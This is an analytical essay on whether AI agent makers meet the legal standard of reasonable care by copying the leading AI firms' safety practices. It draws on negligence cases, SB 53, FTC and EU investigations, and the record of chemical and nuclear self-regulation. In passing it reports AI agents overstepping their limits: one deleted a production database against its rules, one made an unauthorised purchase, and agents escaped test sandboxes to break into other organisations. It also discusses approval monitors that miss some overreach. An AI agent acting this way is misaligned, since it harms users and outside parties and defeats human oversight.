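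Hurwitz and Lu gave ChatGPT their case summaries and an outline of the article, had it draft the parts on the survey and on AI, and then revised the draft. The published article contains errors, which may or may not come from ChatGPT's draft. One footnote attributes the phrase "collective and cumulative learning" to Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, but the phrase does not appear there. Another combines the names of two cases, one from Pennsylvania and one from New York, into a case that doesn't exist. Lawyers should therefore check the article's description of any case against the court's opinion before relying on it.

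Hurwitz and Lu's main finding is better supported, because it agrees with Hand and later rulings. They conclude that following a standard is "almost never conclusive" and that breaking one is rarely enough by itself to prove a claim. In a 2013 ruling listed by Go Syfert, a federal appeals court wrote that "even formal industry standards are not dispositive". The clearest exceptions are cases where a statute gives a standard legal force.

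Courts also ask whether a standard applies to the defendant. Some have refused to use workplace safety rules against manufacturers because the rules were written for employers. A claimant who sued Anthropic would have a similar problem with AIUC-1, which places no requirements on model providers. A Wisconsin case about a voluntary standard included evidence about whether the committee behind it represented a broad range of interests. An opponent could question the Singapore report on agents on the same grounds, since employees of the leading firms contributed to it.

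When a case involves industry standards, much of the judge's work is deciding what the jury may hear about them. Jurors usually learn about standards from an expert witness, and the judge may exclude an expert who names a standard without explaining how it applies. An expert on AI agents would need practices to compare with the defendant's, and the leading firms have published some of the most detailed advice available. Jurors could therefore hear a lot about what Anthropic and OpenAI do, even if the judge tells them that those firms' practices are only evidence of reasonable care.

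According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts also generally reject punitive damages, which punish a company beyond the victim's loss, when the company complied with the relevant standards. Compliance suggests that it did not knowingly disregard a danger. An agent maker that copied the leading firms might still lose a case, but it would probably pay less in damages.

### Standards that arrive after the accident

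A standard may not exist yet when an accident happens. In one of the surveyed cases, a Mississippi court refused to treat an engineering standard from 1975 as proof of what the industry knew in 1974. In another, a federal appeals court let a claimant use a later standard for a different purpose, to show that a safer design had been feasible.

This distinction will often matter for agents because AIUC revises its standard every quarter, and a claimant might find that the relevant control was added a month after the accident. The new control would be weak evidence of what a careful company would have known, but it could help show that the precaution was possible.

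Courts have rules to stop juries from treating every repair after an accident as an admission of fault. A claimant who cited Railway's new delay on deletions would have to deal with those rules. But Railway's web dashboard already had a 48-hour delay before PocketOS lost its database, so a claimant could show that the precaution was feasible without mentioning the later repair.

### When a court treats the agent as a product

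A claimant may sue over a defective product instead of careless conduct, arguing that the design was unsafe, that the maker built one item incorrectly or that the warnings were inadequate. Van der Merwe and colleagues found little case law in 2024 on whether software counts as a product, but the most common answer was that it does not unless it is part of a physical object.

Industry practice can have less influence when a product's design is alleged to be defective. In 2023 Pennsylvania's highest court ruled that a manufacturer facing such a claim could not use its compliance with industry standards to show that the product was safe. The court thought this evidence would shift attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. If a Pennsylvania court treated an AI agent as a product, the agent's maker might not be able to tell the jury that it had copied Anthropic's design. California's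 highest court has taken a middle position, allowing evidence of industry custom for limited purposes, such as showing whether another design was feasible and what it would have cost.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's death, might have clarified how these rules apply to AI. In May 2025, a federal court allowed the main claims, which concerned a companion chatbot, to proceed. The parties reportedly settled in January 2026, before an appeals court could rule on the law. Discussing the case, Hurwitz and Lu ask what industry practice means when "the practice may be set by a small number of firms".

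### The PocketOS accident under these rules

*Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) adds details about the deleted database. PocketOS had given its agent explicit safety rules, which the agent broke. The access token was in an unrelated file, and the backups were stored close enough to the database for the same command to delete them too.

If PocketOS sued Railway, it would have a good argument under Hand's cost test, because the missing delay was probably cheap to add. Railway might reply that other cloud hosts also carried out such commands at once. If true, that would help its defence, but a court could still find that all the hosts had been careless.

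PocketOS might also have to bear some of the loss, as the barge owner did. It left a token with broad powers where the agent could find it, even though the leading firms all recommend limiting an agent's access. Railway could argue that this was its customer's mistake, and PocketOS could reply that Railway should have offered narrower tokens or made the danger clearer.

A claim against the maker of Cursor would probably depend on the missing confirmation step. PocketOS could point out that OpenAI's Codex asks for approval before using the network, and use Hand's narrower reasoning to argue that OpenAI was right and Cursor too lax. Cursor's maker could cite Anthropic's evidence that users approve about 93% of requests. But that figure would not settle whether a confirmation step would have worked here, because people who approve routine edits without much thought might still stop at a request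 to delete a production database.

Industry practice might never matter in these lawsuits, because the companies' contracts could limit or exclude their liability. The car rental firms and their customers would face a different obstacle because, as Choi explains, courts often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial losses, though a minority of courts allow some. The outcome could therefore depend more on whether a deleted database counts as property damage than on whether the agent maker followed the leading firms' advice.

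### Air Canada's chatbot and Tesla's Autopilot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ruled against Air Canada after its chatbot told a customer about a refund policy that did not exist. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure the chatbot was accurate, and awarded the customer about C$650 in damages.

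The tribunal did not compare Air Canada's precautions with those of other airlines or AI companies. It had little need to, because the airline's own website stated the correct policy on another page. The ruling shows that a company can lose a case over its chatbot without proof of industry practice. But it is weak evidence of how courts will treat agent makers, because it doesn't bind other courts and Air Canada was using the chatbot to answer its own customers' questions.

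In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida lawsuit over a crash involving the company's Autopilot system, Tesla wanted to use SAE J3016, an industry standard that classifies driving systems by how much of the driving they do. Tesla wanted to show that its system was at level 2, where a person must supervise the car at all times. The claimants asked the judge to exclude the standard, arguing that it would unfairly influence the jury. The judge allowed it, but in August 2025 the jury still ordered Tesla to pay more than $240 million.

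That result is consistent with the general rule that a standard can be evidence without deciding the case. J3016 defines levels of automation and does not determine whether a car has enough safeguards, so the result doesn't show that the jury thought the standard was wrong. Agent makers may face similar arguments. OpenAI's terms require users to supervise its agents, and the company could cite those terms after an accident. A claimant could reply that people predictably stop paying attention, so the agent should have needed less supervision or made supervision easier.

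### Has a court measured an agent maker against the leading firms?

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have used the leading AI firms' practices to judge reasonable care. Hurwitz and Lu do not describe such a ruling, and neither do the lawyers who write about negligence and AI. These sources do not cover every court's records, so an obscure or very recent decision could exist. The Air Canada ruling concerned a company that used a chatbot, and Tesla relied on an automotive standard unrelated to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Microsoft.

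Regulators' public comments don't settle how much care companies should take. In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, said he would keep resisting attempts to treat AI tools as if they were people, so he may have little sympathy for companies that blame an agent for an accident. But Brinsa notes that no rule, statute or court ruling supports his position yet, and it concerns who is responsible, not how much care they should have taken.

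Existing cases support the third premise better when a claimant uses the leading firms' practice to argue that a company did too little than when a company uses it to argue that it did enough. Hand's opinion suggests that even one firm's example can help a claimant. A company that copied the leading firms would have useful evidence but not a guaranteed defence. However, Hurwitz and Lu think courts may be tempted to accept well-known AI frameworks as good enough, because otherwise a jury would have to judge unfamiliar technology with little guidance.

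### Whether publishing a safety policy exposes its author

Och warns in *Negligence & AI* that claimants may use a company's internal policies and public statements to argue that it set itself a standard and then failed to meet it. Suppose an agent maker promises that a person will approve every payment above $1,000, but its agent sends $40,000 to a fraudster without approval. The claimant no longer has to persuade the jury that an approval step was sensible, because the company had already said so.

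The promise would not automatically create a legal duty. Hurwitz and Lu report that courts usually treat internal policies as relevant but not decisive. A claimant who argues that a company took on a new duty by publishing a policy normally has to show that someone relied on the policy or that the company's conduct increased the risk. A stranger who had never heard of the policy would struggle to prove reliance, but could still offer the broken promise as evidence of carelessness.

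False safety claims create a separate risk. In one of the surveyed cases, a court allowed expert evidence that a company had advertised compliance with a safety standard without testing for it. If an agent maker claimed to have tested its product against hidden instructions but had only read about such tests, that claim could be used against it under consumer protection law as well as in a negligence case.

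Publishing can also reveal what a company knew. Anthropic has reported that its automatic approval mode catches about 83% of cases where the agent oversteps, so a claimant could argue that the company knew the other 17% would get through. Anthropic could answer that no safeguard is perfect and this one was still worth using. A competitor could have a harder time defending itself if it relied entirely on users' approval after Anthropic had publicly explained why that often fails, because it could not easily claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

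Having no written policy is also risky, because a claimant can demand internal documents during a lawsuit, and the company may then struggle to show that it thought about safety at all. Och recommends policies that are realistic, match the level of risk and describe what the company actually does. A company could also protect itself with vague wording, such as a promise of "appropriate" oversight. A broken promise would then be harder to prove, but other agent makers would learn little from the policy about what to do.

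## When legislators and regulators adopt industry practice

A legislature can turn a common practice into a legal duty without waiting for a court to weigh it as custom. In the nineteenth century the Master Car Builders' Association, a railway trade body, began writing technical standards for couplers, brakes and signals. According to Hurwitz and Lu, federal law had adopted those standards by the early twentieth century, and courts then treated them as a minimum. Ignoring a standard made a railway look careless, and even one that followed them all could still lose, though its compliance was useful evidence.

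A statute applies whether or not the practice it adopts is already common in the market. If legislators copied the leading AI firms' practices, the third premise could therefore be true even for agent makers that had never read those firms' advice. That would depend largely on which practices the law adopted and what legal effect it gave them.

### When breaking a statute counts as negligence

A claimant normally has to persuade a jury that a careful company would have taken a particular precaution. If a statute requires the precaution, the court may treat breaking the statute as carelessness in itself, which lawyers call negligence per se. The statute must aim to protect people like the claimant from the kind of harm that occurred. New York's highest court applied this rule in *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), which involved travelling at night without the lights the law required.

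Suppose a state required agents to get human approval before deleting a customer's database. PocketOS could point to the missing approval without having to show what Anthropic or OpenAI do. It would still have to prove that an approval step would have prevented the loss. A driver whose booking disappeared might not be able to rely on the statute, because the legislature wrote it to protect database owners.

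The breach must also be relevant to the alleged carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a patient sued a man who had injured her while practising medicine without a licence. The court held that the missing licence did not by itself prove that the treatment was careless. By the same reasoning, an agent maker that filed a safety report late would have broken the law, but the delay would be weak evidence that its agent was unsafe.

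Hurwitz and Lu find that specific rules have the most effect. A law requiring headlights at night can define reasonable care, whereas a general duty to provide a safe workplace usually only informs the court's judgement. If a statute required "appropriate" oversight of agents, the jury would face nearly the same question as before and might again look to the leading firms' practices. Even a specific rule sets only a minimum, so a company that obeyed it could still be negligent for omitting another precaution.

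### Presumptions and safe harbours

Legislators can also protect companies that follow a standard. Under Article 40 of the European Union's AI Act, regulators must presume that a general-purpose model meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to standards recognised under the Act, to the extent that the standards cover those requirements. This presumption concerns compliance with the Act and does not decide negligence claims.

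A safe harbour gives stronger protection. Washington State's payment card law, for example, shields businesses that comply with the card security standard from some claims by banks. The card networks wrote that standard, so the law gives legal force to dominant companies' rules.

The legal effect matters greatly to anyone who suffers a loss. Suppose an agent maker follows an approved standard that requires logs but no approval step, and its agent then deletes a client's database.

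| Effect of following the standard | What the client must show to win |
|---|---|
| Evidence of care | A careful company would have added an approval step |
| Presumption of care | The same, with evidence strong enough to overcome the presumption |
| Safe harbour | The company did not really follow the standard, or the protection does not cover this claim |

Hurwitz and Lu suspect that many AI companies want standards partly for protection against lawsuits. They warn that a standard rarely provides that protection unless the legislature has expressly said it does.

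### When federal rules displace state claims

Negligence claims in the United States mostly arise under state law, which federal law can override. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a claim over a car without a driver's airbag because it conflicted with a federal safety standard. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court blocked certain claims about medical devices that had passed federal approval, because Congress had expressly displaced those claims. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), it allowed a claim over a drug's warning label even though a federal agency regulated such labels.

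Detailed federal regulation of AI would therefore not automatically end negligence claims. Judges would ask whether Congress had clearly displaced those claims, or whether a particular claim conflicted with the federal rules. If Congress did displace them, a federal rule based on the leading firms' practices would become the most a claimant could demand, and no jury could find that the whole industry had lagged.

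Congress has considered overriding state AI laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would also have required twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that a Senate draft in September would have created a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

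Ordinary negligence claims rest on judges' past decisions, so they could continue even if state AI statutes were frozen. A company could escape a state's reporting duties and still face a jury. Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that at the end of September Congress was at an impasse and President Trump still opposed legislation.

### California's SB 53

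California has gone furthest in writing the leading firms' voluntary practices into law. SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the country's first frontier AI safety law. The table compares the law's main duties with what the firms were already doing.

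| Duty under SB 53 | Earlier voluntary practice |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Company safety policies, from 2023 |
| Publish transparency reports | System cards for models |
| Share assessments of catastrophic risk | Partly covered by companies' own risk reports |
| Report critical safety incidents to the state | Disclosure when a company chose to make it |
| Protect employees who report safety violations | Internal policies, without the force of a statute |

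The duty to publish a framework mostly restates what the firms already did. According to the California Legislature's summary of the bill, a large developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. Because the law requires developers to implement their frameworks, a company that ignores its own may be breaking the law, although it still decides much of what the framework contains. This could encourage companies to promise less so that they are less likely to violate their own frameworks.

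A developer must also describe its approach to incorporating national standards. This brings federal guidance into state law without requiring any particular precaution. A developer could presumably explain that it had adopted some recommendations and rejected others.

The leading firms supplied the model for SB 53, but they were not its official sponsors. The California Legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's sources. The findings in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) draw on an expert report on frontier AI that the governor had released. An earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, passed the legislature in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A law may be easier to enact when it requires what leading firms already do, though one veto is not enough to show this.

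SB 53 does little about ordinary accidents involving agents. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* explains that the law focuses on developing frontier models, whereas the Colorado AI Act covers the downstream use of high-risk systems. Under SB 53, OpenAI has duties for the frontier models that its agents run on, but a small company that only builds on someone else's model would normally have none.

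PocketOS would therefore struggle to use SB 53 to prove negligence. The law is about catastrophic risks, and a rental company's lost bookings are far less serious. A claimant could quote the legislature's finding that safety depends partly on developers "taking due care" in proportion to the risks they can foresee, but that finding doesn't identify any precaution the developer should have taken.

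Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If other states copy it, they too will require company safety policies. The more specific practices that protect an agent's users, such as narrow permissions and confirmation before deletion, would remain voluntary.

### Federal guidance that nobody has to follow

NIST's work on agent security, which the leading firms and others have advised on, is closer to those everyday precautions. *NIST's Agent Standards Are Voluntary* (Nair, 2026) reports that NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February and that guidance for fields such as healthcare and finance is expected in the last quarter of the year.

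Nair argues that this guidance will become binding in practice because claimants' lawyers will present it as the measure of reasonable care. The article appears to be machine-written and cites no case in which a court has treated agent guidance this way. Courts usually admit voluntary standards only as evidence, so the prediction also goes beyond their usual practice.

A more modest version of the argument is plausible. Hurwitz and Lu expect that a court may eventually ask whether an AI developer followed NIST's risk framework or an equivalent process of its own. They think the guidance would first have to become part of professional practice and expert testimony, because official publication alone would not be enough.

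The leading firms could gain influence through this process. Suppose several of them tell NIST that an agent should ask before deleting data, and NIST recommends this. A claimant's expert could then cite a government document, which might impress a jury more than OpenAI's product manual. The expert would still have to explain why the recommendation suited the defendant's agent, but the practice would no longer look like one competitor's preference.

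However, the firms would not necessarily have originated the practice. Much of what they told NIST came from established computer security, and other companies and organisations gave similar advice. To show that the leading firms had shaped the guidance, we would need to find recommendations that were distinctive to them and that NIST would not otherwise have made.

### Protection in return for an outside audit

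Some proposals would give private auditors a more direct role in deciding what counts as careful. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) describes giving companies immunity from liability if they accept measures such as outside audits and public disclosure. In a milder version, the government would license the auditors, and their approval would create a presumption of care that a claimant could rebut.

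The attraction for a small agent maker is that it could learn what it needed to do before an accident, instead of waiting for a jury to decide afterwards. Haykel also notes that immunity could make companies more open about their practices, since they would have less reason to fear that a disclosure would help someone sue them. Auditors could then spot common failures earlier.

The protection risks removing an agent maker's reason to do anything the auditor hasn't asked for. In the earlier example, an approval step cost $5,000 a year and prevented $16,000 of expected losses. If the approved standard omits that step, an agent maker that would otherwise have to pay for all of the losses could lose its financial reason to add it.

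| Protection after approval | Yearly liability saved by adding the step | Worth $5,000 to the company? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $16,000 | Yes |
| Presumption that claimants overcome half the time | $8,000 | Yes |
| Presumption that claimants overcome a quarter of the time | $4,000 | No |
| Full immunity | $0 | No |

The company would stop paying for the step once claimants succeeded in fewer than about 31% of cases. Its customers would still be $11,000 a year better off if it paid and passed on the cost. A presumption can therefore preserve some pressure to improve only if claimants have a realistic chance of overcoming it. A small business without access to the agent's logs could find it difficult to do so.

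This problem is worse when the standard is new. Hurwitz and Lu observe that the law has usually settled on standards only after accidents and experience, whereas governments want standards for AI while people still disagree about its risks. An early approval scheme could protect companies for following practices that later turn out to be inadequate. Frequent revision, like AIUC's quarterly updates, would reduce that risk, but the law would then have to specify whether an approval still protected a company after the standard changed.

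Trout and colleagues want governments to recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or purchasing rules. They also want accreditation programmes for auditors. Trout's employer maintains the AIUC-1 standard, so a government that recognised it would need its own evidence that certified agents cause fewer losses.

Audits can't prevent every accident either. In February 2025 OpenAI's Operator spent $31.43 of a journalist's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent such purchases. Haykel uses this case to argue that agents may cause harm even when their makers haven't been grossly careless. Haykel also describes no-fault compensation, which would pay the victim without an inquiry into whether anyone had followed the right standard.

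### The Federal Trade Commission and broken promises

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without a new AI law. It has broad power to sue companies over unfair or deceptive practices and has used it against companies that failed to take reasonable measures to protect customers' data, as Milwaukee Sun's *FTC probes AI labs over potential risks to consumers* explains. The FTC could judge whether an agent maker's safeguards are reasonable by comparing them with those of the leading firms, but it has not yet published a decision that does so.

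At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson explained why he objects to treating agents as people. He argued that responsibility should not pass to a tool when it does what someone told it to do. He said that when AI companies have claimed a system escaped human control, the records later showed that it was doing what it had been told.

Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, thinks Ferguson's emphasis on records creates a de facto federal standard, under which companies will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions the agent had and what limits applied. Such logs would help a company answer the FTC's questions, but Ferguson's remarks don't oblige anyone to keep them.

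Ferguson's account also fits some accidents better than others. Brinsa points out that the PocketOS agent broke its written instructions but never exceeded its access. Even if a log showed exactly what happened, PocketOS, Cursor's maker and Railway might still argue over who should have prevented it.

His earlier decisions suggest he would limit how far model providers are held responsible. In 2024 he dissented from an FTC case against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake reviews. He thought a provider should be liable for a customer's misuse only if it knew, or had reason to know, that the customer would break the law. On the same day he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving consumers about what its AI could do. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

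On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which gives the FTC a new promise to examine. According to Duball, its four points include independent audits, monitoring of models' capabilities and alignment, internal controls to stop models hacking other systems, and a board committee to review progress. Duball does not list Microsoft among the signatories.

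Trump called his voluntary accord with AI leaders on AI standards "morally binding" but announced no means of enforcing it. He told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*, 2026). Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, replied that self-regulation by large technology companies had been a "proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026).

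Zweifel-Keegan argues that the FTC could enforce the commitments anyway, presumably because a company that breaks a public promise may have deceived its customers. Enforcement would make a voluntary practice legally binding on the firms that promised it, but would not directly bind an agent maker that had promised nothing. The argument therefore supports the third premise only for the leading firms.

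Ferguson has also said that the government shouldn't listen only to established companies about how to regulate them. He advises being suspicious of AI companies that seek new regulation and exemptions from competition law at the same time (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Anthropic's chief executive had recently asked for rivals to be allowed to coordinate a slower pace of development.

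The FTC is investigating several AI developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over agents that escaped test environments and attacked other organisations. It also plans to demand information from METR, which both companies had used to examine such incidents. The Milwaukee Sun describes the investigation as the first official US enforcement action on rogue agents. The FTC's demands could reveal how closely the firms follow their own safety advice, which outsiders can rarely check.

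Other laws are harder to apply to these incidents. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that hacking laws are poorly suited to agents, partly because the main federal law requires that a person intended the access. A class action against OpenAI may test a Californian computer crime law instead. The company's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets, and the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence.

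### The European Commission's planned investigations

The same incidents may lead to the first formal investigations of this kind under the EU's AI Act. On 4 December 2026, Bloomberg reported that the European Commission was preparing to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month or in January. The Commission said it had only requested information and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). If it finds a breach, it can fine a company up to 3% of the company's yearly sales.

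Under the AI Act, companies that build the most capable models must evaluate and limit the dangers those models create. This requirement overlaps with the leading firms' safety policies, but the Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August. Two companies had already provided documents voluntarily, which the AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for these rules, considered insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

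The Commission's questions cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. The leading firms also recommend isolation, but they let agent makers choose how strict it should be. Because the Commission asks whether models can break out, it could set a higher standard than the firms' own practice.

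The Commission may not have the power to demand precautions for models still in testing. The AI Act exempts research, and both companies' agents escaped during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures to assess risk during internal research. Lawyers dispute that reading, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) presents the case as a test of whether the Act covers such escapes. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could demand precautions for a model on sale in Europe but could not regulate how its developer contained it while it was learning to hack.

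## Whether common practice is good enough

If the AI Act's research exemption covers test environments, people outside an AI company have to rely on the company's own precautions while it tests a new agent. The fourth premise is that these precautions are adequate. There is now some evidence on this, because in 2026 agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta broke into other organisations' computers during tests.

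### The case for following the leading firms

The leading firms often see a problem before anyone else because they run the newest models and have the most users. Within weeks of releasing Claude Code, Anthropic noticed that people were approving its requests without much attention. A hotel with a single AI booking agent might need years to collect the same evidence.

They also have the staff to act on what they find in ways that an agent maker with twelve employees could not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company put security ahead of other work in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. Also in April, it paused changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them.

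Another advantage of common practice is that it can change faster than the law. After the veto of SB 1047 in 2024, California had no frontier AI law in force until 2026. Anthropic asked its outside testers for new precautions about five weeks after discovering a fault in its testing.

All this shows that the leading firms can find good precautions, but not that they will look in the right place or pay for precautions that mainly protect other people. Anthropic admits that its security work in the spring overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, and its break-ins happened in those evaluations.

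### Objections and replies

A firm that judges its own safety can overlook its mistakes or describe them too kindly. Outside reviewers help, but the firm usually decides what they see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) saw only the risk report itself when they wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed parts of it, though it removed nothing. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since given METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as employees, and adds that the arrangement raises questions about independence. Reviewers with this access can find much more, but they still need the firm's permission to continue.

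Expensive precautions can also shut small companies out of a market. Suppose a system that watches agents and stops dangerous actions costs $500,000 a year to run. A provider with 5 million users pays 10 cents per user, while an agent maker with 1,000 customers pays $500 per customer. If buyers insisted on the system, the provider would gain from a rule it had helped to write. However, the provider could build the system into its service, so small agent makers would not need to develop their own. They would depend even more on the provider but would probably stay in business.

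A minimum safety standard can become the most that companies do. If buyers ask only whether an agent requests approval before deleting data, an agent maker that also adds an undo function may get no credit for the expense. Courts can still require more than common practice under Hand's rule, unless a legislature has given companies a safe harbour for following it.

Some precautions don't fit smaller organisations at all. Anthropic tells companies that test its unreleased models for hacking ability to block internet access by default, and to have the model try to escape its sandbox before the test begins. A veterinary clinic's booking agent needs internet access, and nobody at the clinic could supervise an escape attempt. The clinic needs simpler precautions, such as a rule that the agent can't cancel more than three appointments without asking a receptionist. The principle of limiting access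 applies to both the testing companies and the clinic, but it is too general to help a jury decide whether the clinic was careful.

A shared practice can fail everywhere at once. If all agent makers use the same filter against hidden instructions, an attacker who gets past it once can attack all their customers. Several filters would limit the damage, though some would probably be worse. A shared filter is also easier to repair, because one fix works for everyone. Whether a shared filter is safer overall depends on whether someone finds the fault before an attacker does.

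### Chemical companies that assessed themselves

Two older industries wrote their own safety rules, with very different results. In the 1980s an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of the US public with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme every member had to adopt.

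The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. It required companies to carry out certain activities but did not set how much pollution they had to cut, so a company could meet a duty to reduce waste by using less office paper. Each company assessed itself once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it never had.

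According to Nash, trade associations have imposed environmental codes in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. A better reputation helps every company in the industry, including those that do nothing to earn it. *Policing Pollution* (Cunningham, 1994) identifies such collective action problems in Responsible Care, and *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses free riding as a general difficulty for industries that regulate themselves.

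King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care cut pollution faster than other chemical companies. They used government records of toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, which covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. Of these firms, 130 were members in 1990 and 160 were members in 1996. The members were large and owned about a third of the plants.

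Some chemicals are far more dangerous than others, so King and Lenox divided the pounds of each chemical emitted by the size of spill that triggers emergency action under federal rules. The threshold is 1 pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 10 pounds of arsenic counted as 10 and 10,000 pounds of the alcohol counted as 2. They then estimated what a plant of a given size and type would normally emit each year, and scored each plant by how far it was above or below that figure. A company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

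Responsible Care members had worse scores than non-members when the programme began, and they improved more slowly afterwards. In a second analysis that compared each company with itself over time, the difference in improvement was no longer statistically significant. But that analysis could use only companies that joined or left during the period, and most did neither. The results are therefore good evidence that the programme didn't speed up its members' improvement, and weaker evidence that it slowed them down.

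The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the same decade, so a member could truthfully have told the public that pollution was falling sharply under Responsible Care. King and Lenox could see that this claim would have been misleading only because they had figures for non-members, whose improvement sped up after 1990 while the members' did not. No comparable records exist for accidents involving AI agents.

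The study has limits. Members may have reported their emissions more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. King and Lenox measured emissions but not accidents or injuries to workers, and their statistical models explained little of the variation between companies.

King and Lenox also noticed that, after an accident, a member could use its membership of the programme as a legal defence, to show that it was "not negligent but following commonly accepted practice". Critics fear that the leading AI firms' norms could be used the same way. In the programme's case, the accepted practice had no measurable benefit.

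By 2002 the programme had become stricter, with a new management system and a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to an industry reply in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). King writes in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that a federal report credited the study with a direct role in improving the programme. Outsiders with good data had found the weakness and helped to correct it, more than ten years after the programme began.

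### Nuclear operators that inspected one another

After Three Mile Island, US nuclear plant operators formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which relied on inspections by other plants' staff rather than self-assessment. A consultant quoted in E&E News' *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* says the institute's oversight goes "well beyond" that of the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

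GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a report by the US government's auditors, notes that the institute had no legal authority over the operators. But it could report a careless one to the Commission, which licenses and inspects plants and fines operators that break its rules. According to King and Lenox, the institute twice gave the Commission its assessment of a member. The Commission then did its own inspections, and in one case it ordered a shutdown.

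Operators also had a financial reason to cooperate. Devanney, a blogger who thinks little of the Commission's inspectors, explains that federal law in effect made the operators insure one another, and that a plant outside the institute would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. The NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* says the operators also cooperated because they knew one company's actions could affect them all.

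| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nuclear operators' institute | Leading AI firms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks | The company | Experienced staff from other plants | Mostly the company, sometimes with reviewers it invites |
| Consequence of falling short | Offers of help | Pressure from other operators, dearer insurance, possible referral to the regulator | Bad publicity, and possible action by regulators |
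| Regulator's part | None in enforcing the codes | Licenses and inspects plants, and can close them | Has begun to investigate test incidents |
| Cost of another company's accident | A worse reputation | A worse reputation and a share of the bill | A worse reputation |
| Competition | Strong | Limited by regulation | Strong |

On most of these points the leading AI firms resemble the chemical companies. Like the nuclear operators, though, they are few enough to watch one another. But an OpenAI team inspecting Anthropic would learn valuable secrets, whereas a nuclear operator had little to lose by showing its control room to a utility in another state. Outside auditors could avoid this problem. The firms' September commitment includes independent audits, but it is not yet clear what would happen to a firm that failed one.

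The nuclear evidence is also weaker than the chemical evidence in one respect, because nobody can compare members with non-members when nearly every plant belongs to a programme. King and Lenox rely on another scholar's detailed study for the view that the institute was highly successful. In their own conclusion, they suggest that an industry's rules may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders", such as regulators or independent certifiers.

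The White House commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill considered proposing a version of the institute for oil drilling. The commission's co-chairman said that any such body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal (2010).

### How agents under test reached real companies

To test whether a new model can hack, AI companies hide a piece of information in a fictional company's computers and ask the model to retrieve it. They often switch off the safeguards that customers get, because those would obscure what the model can do. The test is safe only if the model can't reach anyone else's computers.

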